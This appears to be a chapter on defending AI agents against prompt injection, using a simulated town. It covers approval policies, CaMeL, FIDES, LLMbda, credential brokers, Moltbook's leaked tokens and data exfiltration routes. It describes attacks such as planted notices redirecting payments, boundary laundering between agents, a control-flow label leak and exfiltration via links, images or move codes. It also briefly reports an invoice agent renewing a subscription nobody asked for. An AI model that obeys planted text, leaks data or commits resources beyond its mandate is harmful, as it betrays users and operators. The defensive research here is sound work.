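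Binding a token to one server would not have prevented the cancellation of Friday's flour in the earlier example, because the baker sent the email to the right mail server with the right token. The town would need a rule about orders, or a person who noticed the email, to stop it.

### When should a person approve?

Asking a person to approve an action is useful only if the person can see what the action will do. Invariant Labs' demonstration attack on Cursor succeeded even with an approval dialog on screen, because the dialog didn't show the stolen key. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes similar gaps. A button marked "Schedule follow-up emails" may cover five tool calls, including a query over 50,000 customer records. When several agents share a job, each approval screen may show only one agent's part of it.

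An approval screen for the baker should therefore show the exact payee, account number and amount, and whether the town has paid that account before. Ordinary code should fill in the screen from the tool call. If the model writes the screen's text instead, a planted notice can influence that text as well as the payment.

People may also stop reading the requests they approve. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking, and that an attacker can choose a busy moment. Some systems also carry out an action if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can send a request when nobody is likely to respond. These are descriptions of threats, without measurements, and Supabase's similar warning gave no figures either. Habitual approval is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how common it is among people who supervise agents.

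Shi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much careless approval might weaken security. On AgentDojo, 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded when every request was approved automatically, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each request. The difference was small probably because the other rules had already removed most opportunities for attack. But the attacks were not designed to persuade an approver, and a reviewer in a security experiment is likely to be more alert than someone approving requests during routine work.

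Muruaga uses a score to decide which actions justify an interruption:

$$I(a) = w_\rho\,\rho(a) + w_\beta\,Bl(a) + w_\sigma\,Se(a)$$

Here $\rho$ measures how hard the action $a$ is to reverse, $Bl$ how far its effects reach and $Se$ how sensitive the data is, each from 0 to 1. The $w$ terms are weights. Above a chosen threshold, the action needs a single-use approval that covers only that exact action and those arguments, so an attacker can't turn an approval for \$48 into one for \$480. Many small payments could each stay below the threshold, so the system also needs a limit on the total.

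When Muruaga's system refused every action that needed approval, agents' task completion rate under attack was 13.9 percentage points lower than without the system. With simulated approvals, it was 8.6 points lower. Real people would make some mistakes and cause delays that the simulation left out.

In the town, the first payment to a new account and any change to a supplier's bank details justify interrupting a person for approval. Agents can walk, talk and read notices without asking, and a regular order from the usual mill at the usual price needs only a policy check. If nobody answers an approval request, the server should refuse the action.

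### Can anyone write permissions for an open-ended task?

A rule for one $48 payment is easy to write, but an operator may give the baker a broader task, such as keeping the bakery running. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) argues that nobody can list every authorised action for a task stated in ordinary language, so it uses a second model to judge whether each risky call fits the task. Five such judges caught 93.0 to 98.5 percent of malicious calls caused by injected text or poisoned documents.

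The judges also blocked legitimate calls. The best judge that ran locally wrongly blocked about 10 to 20 percent of them. Using two models in sequence reduced this to between 1.9 and 6.7 percent and caught about 92 percent of attacks. If one call in a hundred were malicious, only about 12 to 33 percent of the calls this pair blocked would be attacks. The attackers also knew nothing about the judge. A judge is a model that reads text an attacker may have influenced, so it probably shares the weaknesses that adaptive attacks exposed in filters.

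Progent starts with the rights the request implies and asks for more when the work needs them. *MasDrift* (2026) has a model write one rule for each tool, and the user must confirm the use of any tool whose rule is missing or malformed. Both designs can handle a task nobody planned for, but they rely on a model to translate the request into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the translation is correct. FORGE avoids this problem by requiring a fixed policy before the agent starts, which makes it less adaptable.

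Nobody can list every correct action in advance, as the objection says, but a limit can be useful without such a list. For example, the operator can let the baker choose freely among three approved mills and spend up to $100 a week. Even a persuasive notice then can't make the baker spend more than $100 a week on flour or pay that money to a stranger. Shi and colleagues call such rules generic policies, and a rule written for a single task can't override them. A visitor could still persuade the baker to choose the worst of the three mills. Progent does not try to prevent this, because it permits every choice within the limits.

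The landlord's notice is harder to handle because the user never stated the new rent, so no rule written from the request alone could specify the amount. AgentDojo also plants attacks in the same file that announces the new rent. The operator could allow increases of up to 15 percent and have a person approve anything larger. That would block 12,000 but still let an attacker add a little to the rent. A tighter rule would allow only an amount that the landlord had written, but the system would then have to track where each number came from.

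## Can a system track which data may influence which action?

To enforce a rule that the agent may pay only a rent the landlord has written, the system must know where the number came from when the payment call arrives. An ordinary agent loses track of this once the landlord's notice enters the prompt, because the model mixes everything it reads. In information-flow control, software keeps track of it by attaching a data label to each piece of data and passing the label on to every result that depends on that data. A policy check can then use an argument's source as well as its value.

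### One model plans and another reads

Several of these systems build on the design Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The agent has two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the privileged model's requests and stores each result under a name.

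If the town's operator asks the baker to summarise the latest notice, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest notice, and the controller stores it as `VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`.
3. The controller sends the notice's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `VAR2` to the operator.

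The privileged model receives only the names, so a malicious notice can't cause it to send an email or make a payment. The notice can still take over the quarantined model, which might then produce a false summary or text meant to trick the operator. The controller may pass an answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because it is one category from a fixed list.

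Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

The two-model split stops planted text from adding tool calls, but the text can still change the arguments of planned calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the model return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

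Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, released in March 2025, to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Before the system reads anything untrusted, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

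```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
title   = quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=Text)
send_email(to=address, attachment=fetch_file(title))
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. The interpreter records where each value came from, who may read it and which earlier values it depends on. The notes are untrusted because other people can edit them. The address and title come from the notes, so they are untrusted too.

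Before each tool call, a policy check examines these labels. The policy for sending email might allow addresses the user already trusts and require the user to confirm any others. An attacker who fools the quarantined model still has to get the new address past this check. Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels "capabilities", but the labels describe data and are not tokens like Hardy's.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by others support this for security but show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking suite. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs of ordinary tasks, and one attack succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 18 of the 48 ordinary runs.

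*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, with a similar outcome. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. CaMeL ran through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to systems like CaMeL. The tests count a task as failed if a policy blocks one of its steps, while an agent without these checks is allowed to take any action. In practice, many agents without these checks ask a person to approve every consequential action. A system that tracks data needs to ask only when it can't establish that an action is safe.

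### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a more flexible system, FIDES, at Microsoft. Every value has a label with two parts, one for whether it is trusted and one for whether it is secret. When the system combines values, the result is no more trusted than its least trusted input and no more public than its most secret one. Suppose the baker works out how much flour the bakery can afford:

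```
price = read_notice("flour price")    # untrusted, public
funds = read_balance("bakery")        # trusted, secret
sacks = funds / price                 # untrusted, secret
```

The number of sacks is untrusted because a visitor could have written the price. It is secret because anyone who knows the price could estimate the bakery's funds from the number. A policy check could therefore stop the baker from emailing the number to an outsider or using it in a payment that requires trusted arguments.

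Labels can also name people. Let $R$ be the set of people who may read a value and $W$ the set of people who could have written it. If $z$ combines $x$ and $y$, then

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y, \qquad W_z = W_x \cup W_y$$

Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and anyone who could have written either input could have influenced it.

The same rule applies to a model's replies. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a reply, the reply gets the combined label of the whole prompt. One untrusted notice in the prompt therefore makes every later tool call untrusted.

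FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If reading a field would make the planning model's prompt less trusted, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only its name. The model can then do one of three things:

- pass the variable to a tool without looking inside;
- ask a quarantined model a question about it;
- open it, which makes the rest of the session untrusted.

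Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need a complete program in advance, so the model can choose its next step after seeing a result.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The basic agent puts every tool result straight into its prompt.

| Suite | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
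|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average, and about 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1. FIDES did worse in the Travel suite because the policy lets many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

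Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across all the agents, the discounted cases included attacks that changed the wording of an answer and actions that the policy allowed. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but attackers may still have influenced what the agents said or did.

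### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Some agents don't need an interpreter or a label on each value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Each design gives up some of the agent's flexibility to achieve this.

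| Pattern | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Planted text can still change what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
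| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Planted text can corrupt the quarantined model's answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Planted text can still change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | It protects against text in the user's prompt, not in retrieved data |

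The town could use the action-selector pattern for an agent that directs visitors to the bakery or the mill. Map-reduce would suit sorting notices, because a malicious notice could cause only its own misfiling. The baker needs a more flexible pattern, since the right order may depend on what the mill has in stock.

### A proof for the whole program

An interpreter can track labels and still miss a leak. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, which a program like the following one can exploit:

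```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above 1,000, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing. CaMeL updates labels only on values it changes, so `rich` remains true and public, and the email goes out. Because no email goes out when the balance is low, the email reveals that the balance is high.

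Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which a computer-checked proof rules out such leaks. Take two runs that differ only in their secret inputs, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ give the probability of each publicly visible outcome. The theorem guarantees that some $\omega$ satisfies

$$\mu_0 \le \omega, \qquad \mu_1 \le \omega, \qquad \sum_o \omega(o) \le 1$$

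where $o$ ranges over the visible outcomes. If both runs always finish, the probabilities in $\mu_0$ and in $\mu_1$ each add up to 1. Both must then equal $\omega$, so the secret has no effect on what an outsider sees. A program that sometimes fails to finish can still leak a little. The same theorem can show that untrusted inputs don't affect trusted results.

This is probably the strongest guarantee for agents so far. It applies to every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run, and the proof covers the interpreter that runs them. Real tasks sometimes need an exception, so the language has an explicit command that marks untrusted data as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets.

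Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking suite. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 percent of ordinary tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policy checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planning model is allowed to endorse data without asking anyone. Without endorsement, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

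### Protected agents that mislead each other

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a team of protected agents can still be vulnerable. In its example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction. Neither agent's privileged model ever sees the instruction.

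The orchestrator then puts the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. That agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

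The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which stays in variables. The interpreter rejects a request if its instructions depend on any tool's output. Labels stay attached to data when it moves between agents.

The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

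The improvement from 0.2 percent to zero is small, but every attack that had got past individual protection used boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness could probably exploit it more often. Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes requests from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open the problem of shared state, which is how a town's agents mostly communicate.

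### How distrust spreads through a shared record

Suppose the world server applies the combining rule to whole agents. An agent becomes untrusted when it reads untrusted data, and everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too. Only a trusted agent may make payments.

| Step | What happens | What becomes untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A visitor posts a notice about a lost cat | The notice |
| 2 | The gardener reads the notice | The gardener |
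| 3 | The gardener writes in the town diary that the roses need water | The diary |
| 4 | The baker reads the diary | The baker |
| 5 | The baker tries to pay the mill | Nothing new, but the policy check refuses the payment |

If all twelve agents read every field on every turn, one untrusted notice makes them all untrusted within a single round. Every field they write after that is also untrusted. Because the agents keep memories, they don't become trusted again on their own. The baker can then no longer buy flour, even though nobody attacked the town.

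Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without language models to find out how much a better arrangement of agents could help. Their labels mark secrecy instead of trust, but both kinds spread by the same rule. Most of the simulated tasks consisted of 20 tool calls divided among several agents, and some calls introduced secret data. The measure of lost usefulness was

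$$L = \frac{\text{tool calls with a secret label}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

Arrangements with more direct links between agents lost less, because fewer agents handled data only to pass it on. Across nine arrangements, the correlation between link density and loss was −0.96. With four secret calls per task, sending everything through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the loss, compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. Giving the secret tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. But no arrangement prevented the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

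The central agent in this simulation took on the label of everything it passed along. A world server need not have this problem, though it may resemble that agent, because it is ordinary code and can store each field with its own label. An untrusted notice then need not change the supplier list's label, even if both are in the same database.

### Keeping the baker able to pay

The natural first step is to label individual fields. The server itself records a notice's author and time, so the system can trust those fields even though it can't trust the text. In the example, the gardener's planning model would see that a visitor had posted a notice but not the text, which would stay in a variable. The gardener and the diary would both remain trusted.

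Separate labels help only while the data stays separate. If the server put the notice and the supplier list into the same prompt, the model's reply would be untrusted, no matter how carefully the server had labelled the fields.

Sometimes the gardener needs to know what a notice is about. A quarantined model can then answer a restricted question, such as whether the notice mentions the garden. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. An answer with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among three mills at most about 1.6 bits.

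A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for a planted instruction, but one false "yes" could still cancel Friday's flour if the plan makes the cancellation depend on the notice. Many small answers can also carry more information together, since 20 yes-or-no answers have over a million possible combinations. Costa and colleagues didn't use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well the method works in practice. The extra model calls also take time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the overhead of running such methods as substantial.

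Some information has to be both detailed and trusted, which requires endorsement. If a notice contains an account number for the mill, ordinary code can compare it with the operator's supplier list. If the numbers match, the payment should use the number from the list, so that the server doesn't have to upgrade any of the visitor's text to trusted.

Most free text can't be checked against a list, so a person may have to endorse it. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that can ask the user for this endorsement. Suppose a user wants the agent to complete ten jobs listed in an email. If the user endorses the email before the agent opens it, the agent can do all ten without asking again; otherwise, the user must approve each action separately. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. It also completed up to 9 percent more tasks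 when nobody was available to help.

Endorsing a whole email is riskier than approving one action, because the user vouches for everything in it, including any task an attacker has added. Kolluri and colleagues counted decisions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve, so their results measure how much effort endorsement saves but not how well people notice a planted item. In the town, the operator should endorse single facts where possible, such as "the mill is closed on Friday", instead of whole notices.

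Secret data needs a similar exception, called declassification, when the agent has a good reason to share it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a permission that, like Muruaga's single-use approvals, works once and covers only one exact piece of data and one recipient.

### What the guarantees leave out

A label records where data came from, not whether it is true, and Costa and colleagues assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy. The false locations in Liu and colleagues' attack on robots would pass every check, because they come from the component that normally supplies the state text and would carry a trusted label. A mistake in the operator's supplier list would cause the same failure.

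Labels can also be wrong even if nobody compromises the system. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted description of each transaction but showed the amount, which the researchers had labelled trusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. If an outsider can choose the amount by sending the user money, that field isn't trustworthy. Labels need to account for who can affect a value as well as which program recorded it.

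The guarantees mostly protect actions, so an attacker can still change the content of an answer. If the operator asks for a summary of the notices, a malicious notice can make the quarantined model leave out a complaint or invent praise for a mill, even though the agent makes exactly the calls the operator wanted. A stricter policy could allow only trusted text in messages, but the baker could then never send a summary of anything visitors had written.

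Some tasks also require the agent to read data before it can choose what to do. Costa and colleagues put 5 percent of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks in this category, and about 43 percent of its Banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL can handle such a task only if its program contains branches for whatever the agent might find. Planted text can then influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

These branches are much harder to write in open-ended settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo with plans for operating a computer through its screen. The AgentDojo plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while the most developed version for computer use needed about 41 calls and 40 branches. A simulated town is probably closer to computer use, since other agents keep changing the situation while the baker works.

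The hardest case is a request to do whatever a document says. In both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent, the user had asked the agent to carry out a payment request in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the real request with a false one. The planning model had endorsed the file in advance because it couldn't do the task otherwise. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate payment failed. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded the same kind of attack succeeding against CaMeL and consider it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

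The landlord's notice raises the same problem. The system can require that the new rent come from the notice, but if an attacker can edit that file, the real amount and the false one have the same label. Telling them apart would require either information about who wrote each part, such as the landlord's digital signature, or a phone call to the landlord.

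## How should credentials and hidden facts be kept from agents?

A data label can stop the baker agent from sending a secret to an outsider, but the agent can't send the secret to anyone if it never receives it. Whether the town's designers can withhold a secret depends on what it is for. The model never needs to read the key to the bakery's email account, for example, because other software can add this credential to each request.

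Other secrets are facts within the simulation, called hidden state. Suppose the designers stage a mystery in which the gardener has hidden the mayor's watch. The gardener's model needs the watch's location to play its part, but the constable's model must not receive it. No software can use such a fact on a model's behalf.

### One email through a credential broker

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to store it where the agent's own code runs. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company first built its hosted agent service this way. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them with a prompt injection that made the model read its own environment. The attacker could then use those credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions.

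A credential broker keeps the key elsewhere and adds it to approved requests on their way out. Docker's *Manage credentials* documents a broker for agents that run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments on a user's computer. If the baker ran in one of these sandboxes, an email to the mill would go like this:

1. The operator stores the mail key on the host computer, outside the sandbox, and names the mail service's address as the only destination for it.
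2. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key contains a placeholder.
3. The model writes a tool call with the recipient and the text. The mail tool turns it into a web request and puts the placeholder in the header where the service expects a key.
4. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks its destination.
5. If the destination is the mail service and the connection is encrypted, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
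6. The mail service receives an ordinary authenticated request and sends the email. Its reply returns through the proxy.

Only one line of the request changes on the way:

```
Leaving the sandbox:   Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
Leaving the host:      Authorization: Bearer REAL_KEY
```

If a malicious notice persuades the baker to email its key to a visitor, the visitor receives a useless placeholder. This works only because Docker's proxy substitutes the real key in chosen headers and never in the body of a request. If the proxy also changed the body, the baker could write the placeholder into an email and the proxy would fill in the real key. Docker still labels this way of setting up a key experimental, but it has a more established version with ready-made rules for well-known services.

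Anthropic's current design keeps the credentials for Model Context Protocol tools in a vault. The agent's call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service itself, so neither the model nor the program that runs its loop receives the credential.

For code repositories, Anthropic instead attaches an access token to the local copy while setting up the sandbox, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. If the token is stored in the copy's settings, code in the sandbox might still be able to read it. The vault therefore seems safer.

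### Lifetimes, scope and stray copies

A broker makes credential theft less likely, and a short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works. If a credential lasts for time $T$ and a thief takes it at a random moment, it has $T/2$ left on average. That is six months for a key that lasts a year and half an hour for a token that lasts an hour. An automated attack can do a lot of harm in half an hour, so short lifetimes probably help most with tokens found in old logs or backups.

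OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one service. In the town, only the baker's sandbox should be able to use the payment key. Docker makes a stored key available to all of a user's sandboxes unless the user restricts it to one.

The list of permitted destinations matters just as much. Under the unrestricted setting in Anthropic's vaults, the software inserts a secret into requests to any host that the network rules allow. Anthropic notes that those rules are then the only limit on where the secret can go. If they allow a host that an attacker controls, the attacker could receive the real key.

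Anthropic also argues that narrow scope isn't enough by itself. Relying on it means assuming the model can't do much with a limited token, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve.

A broker makes it easier to rotate keys, or replace them with new ones, because the operator changes each key in one place. Docker's broker can fetch keys from a password manager, and for well-known services it reuses the fetched copy for 55 minutes by default. If the operator cancels the old key at once, the broker's calls may fail until it fetches the new one. If the operator leaves the old key active to avoid this, anyone who stole it can keep using it too. The operator can turn this reuse off.

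After a break-in, the operator has to both stop the agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may not invalidate a token that another service has already received, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Keys can also leak through error messages. A service may repeat a failed request in its reply, including the header with the key. The agent would then read the key, and its software might save it to memory and to the town's log. Docker's proxy masks any custom key it has just inserted if the key appears in the reply, either as plain text or in one of three common encodings. Docker warns that the proxy can miss a key that a service splits across several fields.

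OpenAI recommends that logs record who started a task, what the agent did and what resulted, with sensitive content removed. The town's software should mask keys before it writes anything to a log or memory. If a key has already reached an agent's memory, rotating the key is more reliable than deleting the entry, because other agents may have copied it.

### What a broker can't prevent

A credential broker hides a key from an agent but doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. If a notice leads the baker agent to email a cancellation of Friday's flour order, the broker adds the key to the request that sends the email, as it would for any other.

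Docker's treatment of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their code, has the same limit. A program in the sandbox can't read or copy the private key, but it can request signatures made with it. An attacker who steers the agent could therefore get a valid signature on a malicious change.

An agent can also misuse a credential without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can continue its work. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. A broker should therefore add a key to a call only after a policy check has approved the call.

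### Moltbook's exposed tokens

Moltbook is a social network where agents post, comment and send each other private messages, so it is a very large shared world state. In January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that they could read and change its whole database without logging in (*Hacking Moltbook*).

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, and the code that every visitor's browser loaded contained a key to the database. Such a key is safe to publish if row-level security rules limit what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set up those rules.

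The database held authentication tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a token could take over that agent's account. About 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. The researchers also found 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained keys to other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so the site's mistake also exposed accounts at unrelated companies.

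A broker would have prevented much of this second leak, because an agent can't paste a key into a message if it never had the key. It would not have protected the tokens that Moltbook had issued and stored. The site could have stored only a hash of each token, a value that can be used to check the token but not to recover it. Hashing would still not have been enough while outsiders could edit the database, because an attacker could have replaced a stored hash with the hash of their own token.

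Moltbook secured all the tables within about three hours of Wiz's report. After the site had blocked access to the tokens and private messages, Wiz's researchers found they could still edit any post and changed one as a test. An attacker could have used this access to show instructions to thousands of agents. Wiz does not report any actual theft.

### A separate view for each agent

A broker can't protect the location of the mayor's watch, because the gardener's model has to reason about it. The world server can instead build a separate view of the world for each agent. Nakamura and colleagues write this as a function in Terrarium. If $c$ is everything that is true in the simulation, agent $i$ receives only

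$$z_i = o_i(c)$$

In the town, $o_i$ could be ordinary code that goes through the record and copies only the fields that the agent may read:

| Fact | Gardener | Constable | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours of the bakery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location of the watch | Yes | No | No |
| List of suspects | No | Yes | No |
| The bakery's funds | No | No | Yes |

The server has to apply these rules before it turns the record into text. If it sent the constable everything with a request to ignore the watch, the watch's location would still be in the prompt and could influence the reply. New fields should stay hidden until a designer lists who can read them. If the designer forgets, an agent will lack information, which is usually easier to notice and fix than a leak.

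Other output from the server can also reveal a hidden fact. If the constable looks into the greenhouse and the server reports that it contains one object the constable may not see, the constable learns that something is hidden there. The server should reply as if the object weren't there. Separate views protect hidden facts only if the agents also have separate prompts and memories.

### Can an agent keep a secret?

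Even if each agent's view shows only what that agent is allowed to know, the gardener can still tell the constable where the watch is. Nakamura and colleagues used Terrarium to test whether agents keep secrets, along with other attacks on teams of agents. In each of its three tasks, agents have private information but the whole team shares one score. Ten agents schedule meetings, six choose outfits whose colours should or shouldn't match, and eight run household appliances without drawing too much power from the main grid. The agents plan on shared blackboards before acting.

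The attacks used the meeting task, and every agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In the leak test, one agent had given another some personal details. A later agent, instructed to find out those details, then questioned the recipient. The recipient's system prompt forbade it to reveal private information about any other agent. The answers scored 100 percent on a scale where a separate language model gave 100 for fully accurate answers, 50 for partly accurate ones and 0 for wrong ones.

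The researchers also measured how much an attacker could harm the team's work. They scaled the team's total score $F$ so that the worst possible schedule scores 0 and the best scores 100:

$$U = 100 \times \frac{F - F_{\min}}{F_{\max} - F_{\min}}$$

| Attack | Team's score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 ± 9.0 |
| One malicious agent in the team | 81.7 ± 9.6 |
| Messages poisoned once | 80.8 ± 7.8 |
| Messages poisoned twice | 80.6 ± 8.9 |
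| Messages poisoned three times | 79.1 ± 5.4 |

The largest loss is 2.7 points, which is small compared with the spread of the scores. A loss of 0.1 points doesn't support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that a single malicious agent is enough to misalign the whole system. A narrower attack, such as moving one particular meeting, might still succeed without lowering the total score by much.

Another attack, which worked in all 30 runs, filled the agents' context with so much text that the model's interface returned an error. In these tests, the team's schedule withstood attack much better than its secrets or its ability to keep running.

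The tests used one small model from 2025, and a current model might guard a secret better. Still, a sentence in the system prompt is weak protection. Terrarium's blackboards offer a partial alternative. A message on a board with two members reaches only one other agent, although that agent can repeat it elsewhere.

### Only the data the task needs

The gardener needs to know about the watch when the constable asks questions, but not when ordering seeds. *AirGapAgent* (2024) applies this idea to personal assistants by giving an agent only the data its current task requires. It is meant to prevent context hijacking, in which another party misrepresents the situation so that private data seems relevant. A seed merchant's agent might invent an emergency and ask for the gardener's medical history. An assistant can't reveal that history if it isn't in the prompt, however convincing the story is.

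The software should choose the data before the agent reads anything from the other party, or the same story could influence the choice. For a routine task such as ordering seeds, the world server can use a fixed list. An open-ended task probably needs a model to choose the data, and that model will sometimes leave out something useful.

Later research has moved from single assistants to agents that interact with one another, as in Terrarium. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) studies attacks on an assistant that communicates with outside parties to plan trips.

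Data minimisation can't help when the secret is what the conversation is about. In a mystery game, an agent playing the gardener must know where the watch is when the constable asks, and might reveal it by accident. That may be good play. If the hidden fact is a real person's address, the designers should leave it out of the simulation.

### How data gets out

An agent that holds private data and also reads text from strangers can leak that data in many ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls them almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link will do. In the town, the main routes are these:

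| Route | How data leaves | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The agent puts the data in a web address, and the attacker's server records it when someone clicks | Removing links to unapproved sites |
| Image | The agent puts the data in an image's address, which the reader's browser loads without a click | Blocking images from unapproved sites |
| Message | The agent includes the data in an email or a remark | Restricting who can receive messages |
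| Tool argument | The agent adds the data to a search query or another input | Checking each argument before the call |
| Public field | The agent writes the data on the notice board or in a stall's name | Treating the field as a message to everyone who can read it |

Leaks through public fields are easy to overlook because the data never leaves the world server. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent wrote the stolen tokens into a support ticket, and the attacker could read them by opening it.

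An agent can leak data even through its movements. An agent that chooses among sixteen market stalls conveys up to four bits per move, so nine moves could convey a ten-digit account number. Getting an agent to follow such a code would be hard, so designers should deal with leaks through free text first.

### EchoLeak

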